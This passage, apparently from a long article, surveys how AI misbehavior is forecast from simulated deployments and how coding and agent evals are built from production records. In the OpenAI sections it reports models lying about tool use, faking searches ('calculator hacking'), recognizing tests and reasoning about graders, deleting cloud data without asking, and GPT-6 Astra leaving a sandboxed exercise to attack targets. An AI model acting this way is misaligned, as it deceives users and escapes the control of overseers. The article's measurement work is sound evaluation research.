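They fitted α and β to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then plugged in GPT-5.4's failure rate to get a forecast. Three models are very few for fitting two parameters, and the method works only for the nine categories in the hard set. Five of those categories are shown below, with rates per 100,000 replies.

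| GPT-5.4's behavior | Failure rate on hard prompts | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

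The worst forecasts came from categories in which the hard set had saturated. On non-violent wrongdoing, the three earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none, so the line predicted a rate close to zero, but the real rate barely fell because GPT-5.4 still failed on cases from users that OpenAI had not collected. On extremism, no model had failed any of the hard prompts, so the set could not show a change in either direction.

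A hard set can also signal a problem that doesn't exist. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hard prompts about hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Three releases and nine categories of disallowed content gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts did so for seven.

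The difference depends heavily on one category, extremism. The two methods disagreed about only five of the 13 changes, and three of those were in extremism, where the hard prompts showed 0% every time. On the ten changes in other categories, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven.

A developer also can't know before the release which rates will change a lot. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the hard prompts nine. It is more useful to know how far to trust a method when it forecasts a large change, and by this measure the two methods are close. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold and got the direction right for ten. The failure rate on hard prompts changed that much 17 times, and the direction was right for 13.

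Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, whichever model is in use. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts.

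Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat each alternative. They published their hypotheses in advance and scored each forecast by how low a probability it assigned to the number of cases they later observed. In the results below, a p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

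| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against hard prompts | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the release | p = 0.13 | p = 0.64 |
| April 20, after the release but before the researchers saw the outcomes | p = 0.006 | p = 0.20 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.047 | p = 0.66 |

Only the March forecasts came strictly before the release, and they beat neither alternative by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which did better. They later found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the final p = 0.047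 as confirmatory.

The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change, because its successes and failures roughly cancelled out. Lies about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast a fall to 127. Most of the remaining shortfall against the no-change assumption came from "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but pretends to have searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

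The evidence that representative conversations forecast better than hard prompts is therefore suggestive but not strong. Their practical advantages are clearer, since they give a rate directly, without requiring results from three earlier releases, and they covered all 20 behaviors instead of nine.

Auditing a simulated release can also reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by auditing a simulation of that release. This is one case, and the behavior was fairly common, so an audit might still miss a rarer one.

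### Why real requests are not enough

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations from after the release. These came from the right users at the right time, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment or from chance. They compared this run with the original forecast to isolate the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment's effect corresponds to fidelity error, and the effect of the older conversations is close to mix error, although the researchers measured both as ratios.

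The environment caused the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A team can therefore test its agent on its users' exact messages, in the right proportions, and still badly misjudge a behavior that depends on tools. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem, which they have since fixed. They had generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on.

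For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the environment's effect by simulating the previous model, GPT-5.5, on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviors. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that any error common to both simulations would largely cancel. A team with an imperfect test environment could do the same.

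But while improving the simulation, OpenAI changed it so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. A developer that wants a track record has to keep the old measurement procedure running until it has checked its forecasts.

The mix of conversations may matter more than the small effect of using older ones suggests. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were consecutive models in the same product, only a few months apart, so their users probably asked for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work for a model that can do something new. Misbehavior rates also typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in production than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's instructions, but it suggests that a developer should sample its most recent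 conversations.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users. OpenAI reports that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Tests built from real conversations should be harder to recognize, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and looked for any reasoning about graders or monitoring, which they call metagaming.

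| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 identifies it as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The 26.8% is the average for 15 scheming evals, and most of it comes from one that tests whether a model sabotages safety work. The rate was 43.7% in that eval and at most 14% in the others. A model can also identify a test when asked, even if it didn't think about being tested during the task. For example, GPT-5.2 identified every SWE-bench transcript as a test, but its reasoning on those tasks never mentioned an alignment test.

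GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". These clues appear because the prompts are artificial, not because they are difficult. The experiment did not include Challenging Prompts, but OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evals also draw on production conversations and so avoid this problem. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to prefer real prompts to invented ones, regardless of difficulty.

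### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's next reply can involve hundreds of tool calls, which makes the environment much harder to reproduce. The files, databases and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model saw the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is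 about the rate expected from guessing.

Experiments with simulated customers showed that realistic transcripts don't guarantee accurate rates. But when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, the simulated misbehavior rates were also close to the real ones. This is better evidence than realistic transcripts alone, though it covers only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code.

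OpenAI has since used the method before releasing other agents. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use by its staff. This was not a pure forecast, because some of the conversations came from employees already using an early version of the model.

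The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at recognizing the simulation. On 54,218 Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's attempts, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with Sol's 73, and it still received about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of awareness. This suggests that Astra wasn't just behaving well because it recognized the test, but the check can't detect awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

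### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations, so outsiders need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in production.

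Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were rough but useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three models in the main study, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although no model in the original chats had behaved that way.

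For six behaviors related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor could use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, but would need a different dataset for a coding agent.

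Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check their forecasts against private data, and their grader could usually read the models' hidden reasoning. When they withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviors rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. An outsider could therefore produce forecasts nearly as good, but could not check their accuracy without the private data.

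Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented, high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats and deliberately difficult scenarios can therefore produce similar rankings even when their prompts and failure rates differ. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behavior. They also offer a less encouraging explanation, that common faults such as hallucination may determine much of the Petri score.

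### What a representative sample misses

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but some failures are harmful enough to matter at much lower rates.

Suppose a failure has probability p in each conversation, and a team tests n independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

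| Conversations with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The 54,218 tasks come from the GPT-6 Astra simulation. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and none of Astra's attempts were flagged at that level. This result is reassuring, but it would be unsurprising even if such actions occurred once in 20,000 tasks. The limit also holds only if the grader would recognize every failure. If it would catch only half, the limit doubles.

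Testing on hard prompts reveals rare failures with fewer samples. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one in 100,000 conversations, and the model fails in 1% of those situations. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million, so a random sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure. A team that writes 1,000 realistic versions of the situation should see about ten failures.

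The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that in 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. These figures are a poor guide to how often Astra would do this for an ordinary user, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. But the tests revealed a specific danger and a partial remedy, which the 54,218 routine tasks could not be expected to do.

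Hard prompts based on real incidents may also help make a model safer. After a long-running agent misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI built tests from those failures. It found that improving on the tests led to safer behavior in production. But OpenAI also changed the agent's training and monitoring, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

A team can combine the two approaches if it knows how often the dangerous situation arises. If the model fails ten of the 1,000 written versions and the situation arises in one in 100,000 logged conversations, the estimated production rate is one in 10 million. This is the weighting of hard tasks described earlier, and Williams and colleagues propose a version of it for future simulations. The method works only if the written situations resemble the real ones and the logs contain enough cases to estimate their frequency. When a new model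 gains an ability that earlier ones lacked, the logs contain no such cases, so a team can test for the danger but can't forecast its rate from past frequency.

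## Evals built from production records

OpenAI could forecast misbehavior from users' messages because a grader can usually recognize harassment or an invented search result without knowing what the user wanted. To measure success, a team also needs to know what the user wanted and how to check whether the agent delivered it. Production logs contain many requests, but they seldom include a usable way to check the results.

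Several companies have built evals by picking suitable requests from their production records and adding an environment and a grader. In three of these evals, the best agents passed between 39% and 62% of the tasks. These scores can overestimate or underestimate how often agents succeed in production, because the companies leave out nearly all of their records and the requests they keep differ systematically from what users ask for overall.

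### How Meta turns a session into a task

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes how Meta builds an eval called Harvest from its developers' sessions with a coding assistant. In one session, a developer complained that "the power search filter is not working properly" and pointed the assistant to a file that showed how the filter should work. The REAP pipeline turns such a message into a task in several steps.

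REAP starts from the code change that resolved the request. Meta's assistant logs which of its suggestions end up in the merged code, which links each conversation to the change it produced. REAP drops a change if more than one conversation contributed to it, so that every task pairs one request with one solution. The agent under test receives the developer's message word for word.

Next, REAP recreates the problem by taking the current code and undoing only the change in question. It doesn't use an old copy of the code, as most coding benchmarks do, because Meta keeps its code in one huge shared repository whose search tools index only the latest version, and its compilers and other tools can expire after as little as 30 days. If later edits prevent REAP from undoing the change, it drops the task. Old changes become harder to undo as the code changes, so Meta has to keep renewing the eval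 from recent sessions, which also makes it unlikely that a model saw the solutions in training.

The grader consists of existing tests that fail without the change and pass with it. A build service selects tests that the change probably affects, and a language model keeps those that depend on the changed code. REAP then runs each test three times with the change undone and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail for unrelated reasons, such as a test environment that did not start properly. In a simpler version of the pipeline, some tests that had failed for such reasons ended up in the grader. They later passed whatever the agent did, so an agent that changed nothing could get credit.

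Further filters remove automated messages, requests that tests can't check, and messages that mention the solution's identification number, which an agent could use to look up the answer. For Harvest, Jha and colleagues also kept only conversations in which the developer sent a single message.

The eval's 132 tasks came from a pool of tens of thousands of code changes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of them, the most of the five models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of Opus, too close to rank the three. Two smaller Claude models were clearly behind, and the weaker one solved 42.9%.

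Harvest resembles Meta's work in ways that public benchmarks do not. Its most common programming language is Hack, which Meta developed, and bug fixes make up a smaller share of its tasks than new features or reorganizing existing code. Meta can also use Harvest to study its own product. For example, files explaining the company's code raised the success rate by 6.4 points in a harness with basic tools, but didn't help in one with about three times as many.

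### What the filters remove

Jha and colleagues warn that Harvest's tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than those in Meta's production traffic. Harvest includes only requests that led to a merged change, and it has no documentation work, visual changes or long debugging conversations.

The filters also discard some work by mistake. To check the language model that classifies whether tests can grade a request, two of the researchers reviewed 50 requests it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. They disagreed with three of the acceptances and ten of the rejections, which suggests that nearly all the requests in the eval are testable, but so are about a fifth of those the model rejects. Half of those ten were requests like "Can you add some logs", which the model misclassified as investigations rather than code changes. Such mistakes are acceptable if a team only needs reliable grading,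 but they make the eval less representative because they affect particular kinds of request.

Two things may explain why scores aren't much higher than 58.2%, even though the deployed assistant had contributed merged code to every task after a single message. The developer may have corrected or finished the code by hand before merging it, and the tests may require details that the message left out. Jha and colleagues do not measure how much either matters. Selecting tasks this way probably makes them easier, but the grading may be stricter than the developer was, so it isn't clear whether Harvest's scores are above or below Meta's production success rate.

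### Rebuilding the whole conversation

Developers often decide what they want as they go. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that 87.6% of the coding tasks they reconstructed depended on something the user wrote after the first message. About 14% drew on more than one session, as when a developer planned a feature in one and built it in another.

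The SessionFarmer system therefore rebuilds a whole piece of work. It groups commits that share a session and were made within a day of each other, then uses a language model to remove unrelated conversations and divide the rest into episodes with one goal each. It keeps an episode only if two independent runs agree on where it begins and ends. The code before the episode becomes the starting point, and the code after it the reference solution.

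In 57.9% of the resulting tasks, the original developers had not changed any tests, so SessionFarmer has a language model write new tests for every task. A separate agent, running on the same model, produces up to five broken versions of the reference solution, each violating one requirement. The tests must reject all the broken versions and accept the reference solution. An agent that has not seen the solution then attempts the task, and if the tests reject work that looks correct or accept work that looks incorrect, the model revises them.

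Lu and colleagues applied SessionFarmer to the public SWE-chat sessions to build CropChat, an eval of 242 tasks. The best setup, Kimi K3 in the Codex harness, passed 39.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. In the Pi harness, the same model passed 30.9%, partly because it ran out of time twice as often. The harness made a difference of 8.4 points for Kimi K3 but only 1.1 points for GPT-5.5, so a team can't apply the same correction to every model.

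Some of the remaining failures come from grading errors. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge solutions to 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision. It judged 57.5% of GPT-5.6 Terra's solutions correct, but the revised tests passed only 48.3%. By its judgments, the revised tests rejected about a third of the correct solutions and accepted about a quarter of the incorrect ones. The first drafts of the tests had rejected about two-thirds of the correct solutions. The error rates may differ for tasks whose first tests needed no revision.

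SessionFarmer's results also depend on whose records it uses. On CropEnterprise, a second eval built from a company's private code, GPT-5.6 Terra passed between 15.5% and 20.8% of the 56 tasks, depending on the harness, compared with 25.2% to 26.4% in CropChat. A separate code-quality check rejected 12.6% of the solutions that had passed the tests in CropEnterprise, compared with 2.1% in CropChat. A company that relied on the public eval would therefore have overestimated how well this model handles the company's own code.

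### What a clear task statement leaves out

In one session behind CropChat, a developer asked the assistant to think harder about how to improve a web page that lists posts. The assistant found a fault in the page numbers and proposed better links, translations and page descriptions. The developer replied, "fix them all".

An agent that received only those three words could not know what "them" meant. SessionFarmer therefore replaces the conversation with a statement of six precise requirements. One specifies which page numbers the site must show when a reader is on page 5 of 10, and another requires the message for an empty list to appear in every supported language. A program can check each requirement, and an agent can meet them all without asking anyone.

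Task statements based on the full conversation capture more of what the user wanted than those based on the first message. For tasks that spanned several sessions, statements based on the first message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for statements based on the whole episode. For single-session tasks, the figures were 49% and 78%. An eval that gave agents only the first message and graded them on the finished work would fail them for not guessing decisions the user had not yet made.

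But the new statement also gives the agent a diagnosis at the start, whereas the original assistant had to inspect the page and decide what was wrong with it. The typical CropChat statement is about 350 words long, and no developer typed it. Engineers who reviewed the CropEnterprise statements accepted every one as a description of work they had done. That is good evidence that the statements describe what the developers finally wanted, but it doesn't show that they are realistic requests.

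An agent in CropChat starts with a clearer, fuller request than an agent in production, but it has no user to correct it. The clearer request raises the score relative to production and the missing user lowers it, so the net effect is unknown. Lu and colleagues suggest a variant in which the agent gets only the opening message and a simulated user supplies the rest on request. This would restore the vagueness but also bring back the errors of simulated users. CursorBench instead keeps its requests short.

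### Asking companies what they need

*AlphaEval* got its 94 tasks by working with seven companies for about a month each, instead of searching logs. The researchers watched how people did their work, agreed with each company on which part to test, and had experts supply or check the answers.

One company that handles clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured format, but in meetings it became clear that the work involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting rules, matching them to form fields and checking the results. A company like this may have to settle for testing one step, such as calculating the dates of patients' visits. In another task, an agent reads 24 resumes for an internship and picks six candidates, and the grader compares its choices with the people the company interviewed. The instructions include "passion for cutting-edge technology"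 as a criterion and, like the company's own request, don't define it.

This method can include tasks for which the logs contain no accepted solution. Some procurement problems in *AlphaEval* have no solution because their requirements conflict, and most agents invented a "best effort" answer instead of saying so. REAP could not produce such a task because it starts from a merged change, and an unsolvable problem would not have one.

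However, the researchers preferred companies whose work brought in revenue, produced long deliverables such as reports or complete programs, and came with experts to help write the grading criteria. Short questions are therefore largely absent, although they may be a large part of what an agent's users send. Several companies also raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

The best result was 64.41 out of 100, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Many tasks give partial credit, so the score is not the percentage of tasks completed. It is an equal-weight average of six fields, in which the agent scored between 35.91 (human resources) and 83.35 (procurement). Weighting each field by its number of tasks would give 66.8, but those numbers reflect which companies took part, not what any company's users ask for. For a recruiting firm, the human resources score is more relevant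 than either average.

The choice of harness affected GPT-5.2's scores more than those of Opus, which varied by 11 points. GPT-5.2 scored 54.91 in GitHub Copilot and 39.47 in Claude Code.

*AlphaEval* also reports a survey of 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that a model update would improve their product, seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating it, and 19 relied on developers to do the testing as a side task. The sample is small, but it suggests that many companies lack the staff to interview users for a month or maintain a pipeline like Meta's.

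### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

Alibaba's RealReplicaBench is the most selective of these evals. It tests agents on the work of online merchants, such as choosing suppliers, listing products and arranging freight. 爱范儿's *拒绝「差不多」，电商模型测评迎来「最严厉的父亲」* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that the developers started with about 1.6 million conversations from Accio Work, Alibaba's agent for merchants. They extracted 200,000 records of agents at work, narrowed these to 2,000 high-value workflows, and kept 107 tasks that they could reproduce and grade reliably, or about one for every 15,000 conversations.

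The main problem is how the developers selected the tasks, not how few there are. If they had drawn 107 tasks at random, an agent's score of about 60% would have a standard error of 4.7 points, which is good enough for many decisions. But they chose tasks that had commercial value and a checkable result. That would exclude a merchant's quick question about a delivery, which has too little commercial value, and an open-ended discussion of what to sell next year, which has no checkable result.

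The tasks that survived are demanding. In *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes a task in which a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. The agent must piece together the latest requirements for a laptop stand, find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, flag three fraudulent payment requests, draft a reply and schedule a meeting. The grader makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and a single error means a score of zero.

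Claude Opus 5 completed 66 of the 107 tasks in Alibaba's own harness, 65 in Pi and 60 in OpenClaw. 数字生命卡兹克 points out that people often work alongside the agent in practice, so more of the work gets done than these scores imply. A merchant who notices a wrong meeting date can fix it in seconds, but the grader counts the whole task as a failure.

*AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same figures for an eval called CommerceAgentBench, which is probably RealReplicaBench under a new name. Zhang, the president of Alibaba.com, advises businesses to delegate the kinds of work with high pass rates and keep people involved in the rest. The advice is sensible, but the eval provides limited support for it. Its seven categories average about 15 tasks each, so a 60% pass rate in one category would have a standard error of about 13 points. A business would also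 need to know whether its own listings and supplier searches are as difficult as the ones Alibaba selected.

### The failures that never enter the eval

An eval that includes only requests with an accepted solution leaves out many of the requests on which the deployed agent failed. After a failure, the developer may write the code without the agent or abandon the idea, and the logs may then contain no solution that a pipeline can link to the request. This omission is a form of survivorship bias, and it is the reverse of building a hard set from an earlier agent's failures.

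In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, half of them harder than the rest, the agent succeeded on about 700. If those 700 requests become the eval and the same agent runs again, it passes about 76% of them, against a true success rate of 70%. The difference is modest here because the agent succeeded on many of the harder requests by chance. If it had always solved the same 700 requests and never the other 300, it would score 100%.

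The bias can be worse when the team compares agents. Suppose the old agent always solves those 700 requests, and a new one solves 680 of them plus 200 of the other 300. Production success would rise from 70% to 88%, but the score on an eval built from the old agent's successes would fall from 100% to 97%. The team might reject the better agent because of that drop.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence about the size of this effect. SessionFarmer starts from committed code, whether a person or an agent wrote it, so CropChat includes work that people finished themselves. For 203 CropChat tasks, the researchers knew how much of the committed code an agent had written in the original sessions.

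| Who wrote the original code | Tasks | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote at least 99% | 90 | 36.6% |
| Agent and developer both contributed | 85 | 21.3% |
| Developer wrote all of it | 28 | 26.3% |
| All three groups | 203 | 28.8% |

An eval limited to the 90 tasks that an agent completed almost alone would have produced an average score about eight points higher than one with all 203. The three groups may differ in task size and type, so this is only a rough estimate of survivorship bias. The estimate also excludes work that nobody committed, on which agents may do worse still.

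CropChat has its own survivorship problem. SessionFarmer also applies its code-quality check to the original developers' solutions, which removed 34 of 309 candidate tasks. A poor solution can't serve as a reference, but some of those solutions may have been poor because the tasks were difficult.

Other filters affect scores in different directions. The effects in the table below are inferences, because none of these teams ran agents on the work it discarded.

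| Filter | Eval | Work it removes | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message from the user | Harvest | Longer conversations | Higher |
| Merged change | Harvest | Abandoned requests | Higher |
| Existing tests can check the result | Harvest | Explanations, documentation, visual changes | Unclear |
| At least 100 changed lines | CropChat | Small fixes | Lower |
| High commercial value | RealReplicaBench | Routine questions | Probably lower |

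CropChat offers some support for two of these inferences. The reference solution had a median of 766 changed lines for tasks that no agent solved, compared with about 368 for the others, so removing small fixes should lower the score. Agents passed 36.6% of attempts at tasks from conversations in which the user never objected to the agent's work, and 25.8% of attempts at tasks from other conversations. Most of that difference disappeared when Lu and colleagues adjusted for the number of messages. This suggests that longer conversations lead to harder tasks, although the adjusted estimate is very uncertain.

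### Correcting for the selection

Weighting can't restore types of work that the filters removed completely, but a team can learn about them from the unfiltered logs.

Suppose the team draws 300 production sessions at random, notes which would have passed every filter, and has people judge whether the agent succeeded in each of the 300. The agent succeeded in 54 of the 60 sessions that would have passed (90%) and in 132 of the other 240 (55%). The production success rate is therefore about 62%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The reviewers don't need tests or reference solutions, but they do need enough context to tell whether the user got what they wanted, and some sessions won't include it.

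The sample also shows how much of production the eval covers, which here is a fifth of the sessions. If a new agent scores five points higher on the eval, and the gain is real on the sessions that pass the filters, production success rises by one point. It rises more if the agent also improves on the sessions that the filters remove, but the team can find that out only by measuring the new agent's results with users.

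## Offline scores compared with live results

Companies compared offline scores with live results long before they had AI agents. In 2019 the travel site Booking.com reported on about 150 machine-learning applications, which it had validated in randomized trials on customers, according to MLOps Community's *Learning from 150 Successful ML-enabled Products at Booking.com*. When its teams replaced a model with one that did better offline, business results did not reliably improve. The correlation between the offline gain and the business gain was about −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. Hacklines' *Paper Summary* gives the company's lesson in a heading that calls offline performance "just a health check". One reason offline gains did not reliably help the business is that the old model had often already captured most of the available benefit, which Daily Dose of Data Science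 calls value saturation. Another is that a model trained to attract clicks can get better at that without producing more bookings.

Researchers and companies have since made similar comparisons for agents, but few have measured how often an agent succeeds for its users. Most use a substitute, such as signals from usage logs or an expert's opinion of whether the work is acceptable.

### Where Cursor gets its tasks

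Cursor built CursorBench because public benchmark scores did not match developers' reactions to models. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain attributes the mismatch to the public benchmarks' tasks, grading and age. Most coding benchmarks focus on fixing bugs, while Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a command line, includes puzzles such as finding the best chess move. Many graders accept only a narrow set of solutions, and some benchmarks avoid this by adding artificial requirements to the request. Tasks from public code also end up in training data. As a result, Jain reports, Anthropic's small model Haiku can match or beat GPT-5 on some public benchmarks, although developers find the two very different.

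CursorBench uses requests from Cursor's own engineers. Its Cursor Blame tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, much as Meta's REAP does. Many tasks involve Cursor's private code, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions. The graders are agents, so they can accept more than one solution to a short, vague request. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor also runs each model exactly as its product would, so differences in harness don't add to the fidelity error.

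The company refreshes the suite every few months to match what developers ask for. Between the first version and CursorBench-3, the number of files and lines of code in a typical task roughly doubled. The newer tasks include investigating production logs and running long experiments. Jain acknowledges that lines of code are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a one-line fix can take hours to find. But the tasks grew because engineers were giving agents larger jobs, which is a better reason to make an eval harder than wanting lower scores.

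### What happened to the scores

Cursor also publishes results for later versions of CursorBench, which are much harder. The table shows some of the models that Cursor tested on more than one version. "Medium" and "low" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 52.2% | – | – |
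| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2% | – | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | – | 54.9% | – | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | – | 47.7% | 47.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | – | – | 50.3% | 27.6% |

Composer 2, one of Cursor's own models, scored nine points lower on version 3.1 of the benchmark than on version 3.0. Version 3.0 contained only editing, restructuring and bug-fixing tasks. Version 3.1 added questions about understanding code, finding bugs, planning and reviewing changes, and improved the grading of some older tasks. The broader task mix may well be closer to what developers ask for, but the published scores don't show how much of the drop came from the new tasks and how much from the grading changes.

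Scores then roughly halved in version 4.0, where Cursor added long tasks, including some that test whether the agent understands the user's intent or follows a design. The drop varied by model. Composer 2.5 scored 8.3 points higher than Sonnet 5 at medium effort on version 3.1, but 0.3 points lower on version 4.0, which is effectively a tie. A team choosing between these models would therefore draw different conclusions from the two versions, even though Cursor made both and meant them to represent the same product.

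One possible explanation is that Sonnet adjusted more to the longer tasks. It used 42% more tokens per task on version 4.0 than on 3.1, while Composer used 14% more. Composer still cost much less, at $0.68 per task compared with $2.31 for Sonnet, so a buyer might reasonably prefer it despite the tie.

It isn't clear which version better represents Cursor's users. Jain expected most development work to shift within a year to agents that run for a long time on their own computers. Version 4.0 may be the better forecast if that has happened. If most requests are still short, version 3.1 may be closer to what users send now, and version 4.0 represents the work Cursor expects in the future. A company could settle this by publishing how many user requests of each type it receives and the agent's score on each.

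### Whether CursorBench predicts live results

Cursor also measures how models perform in its product. It combines signals about the quality of the agent's output and how users respond, and looks for several to move together instead of relying on any one. In one of its controlled experiments on live traffic, Cursor removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, and found that the tool mattered most when developers asked questions about large codebases.

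Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match these live measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. This evidence is useful because many teams use evals to choose between models. But the comparison covers only a few models, and Cursor has not disclosed how it combines its live signals. OpenAI, by contrast, published both the forecasts from its Deployment Simulation study and the rates it later measured.

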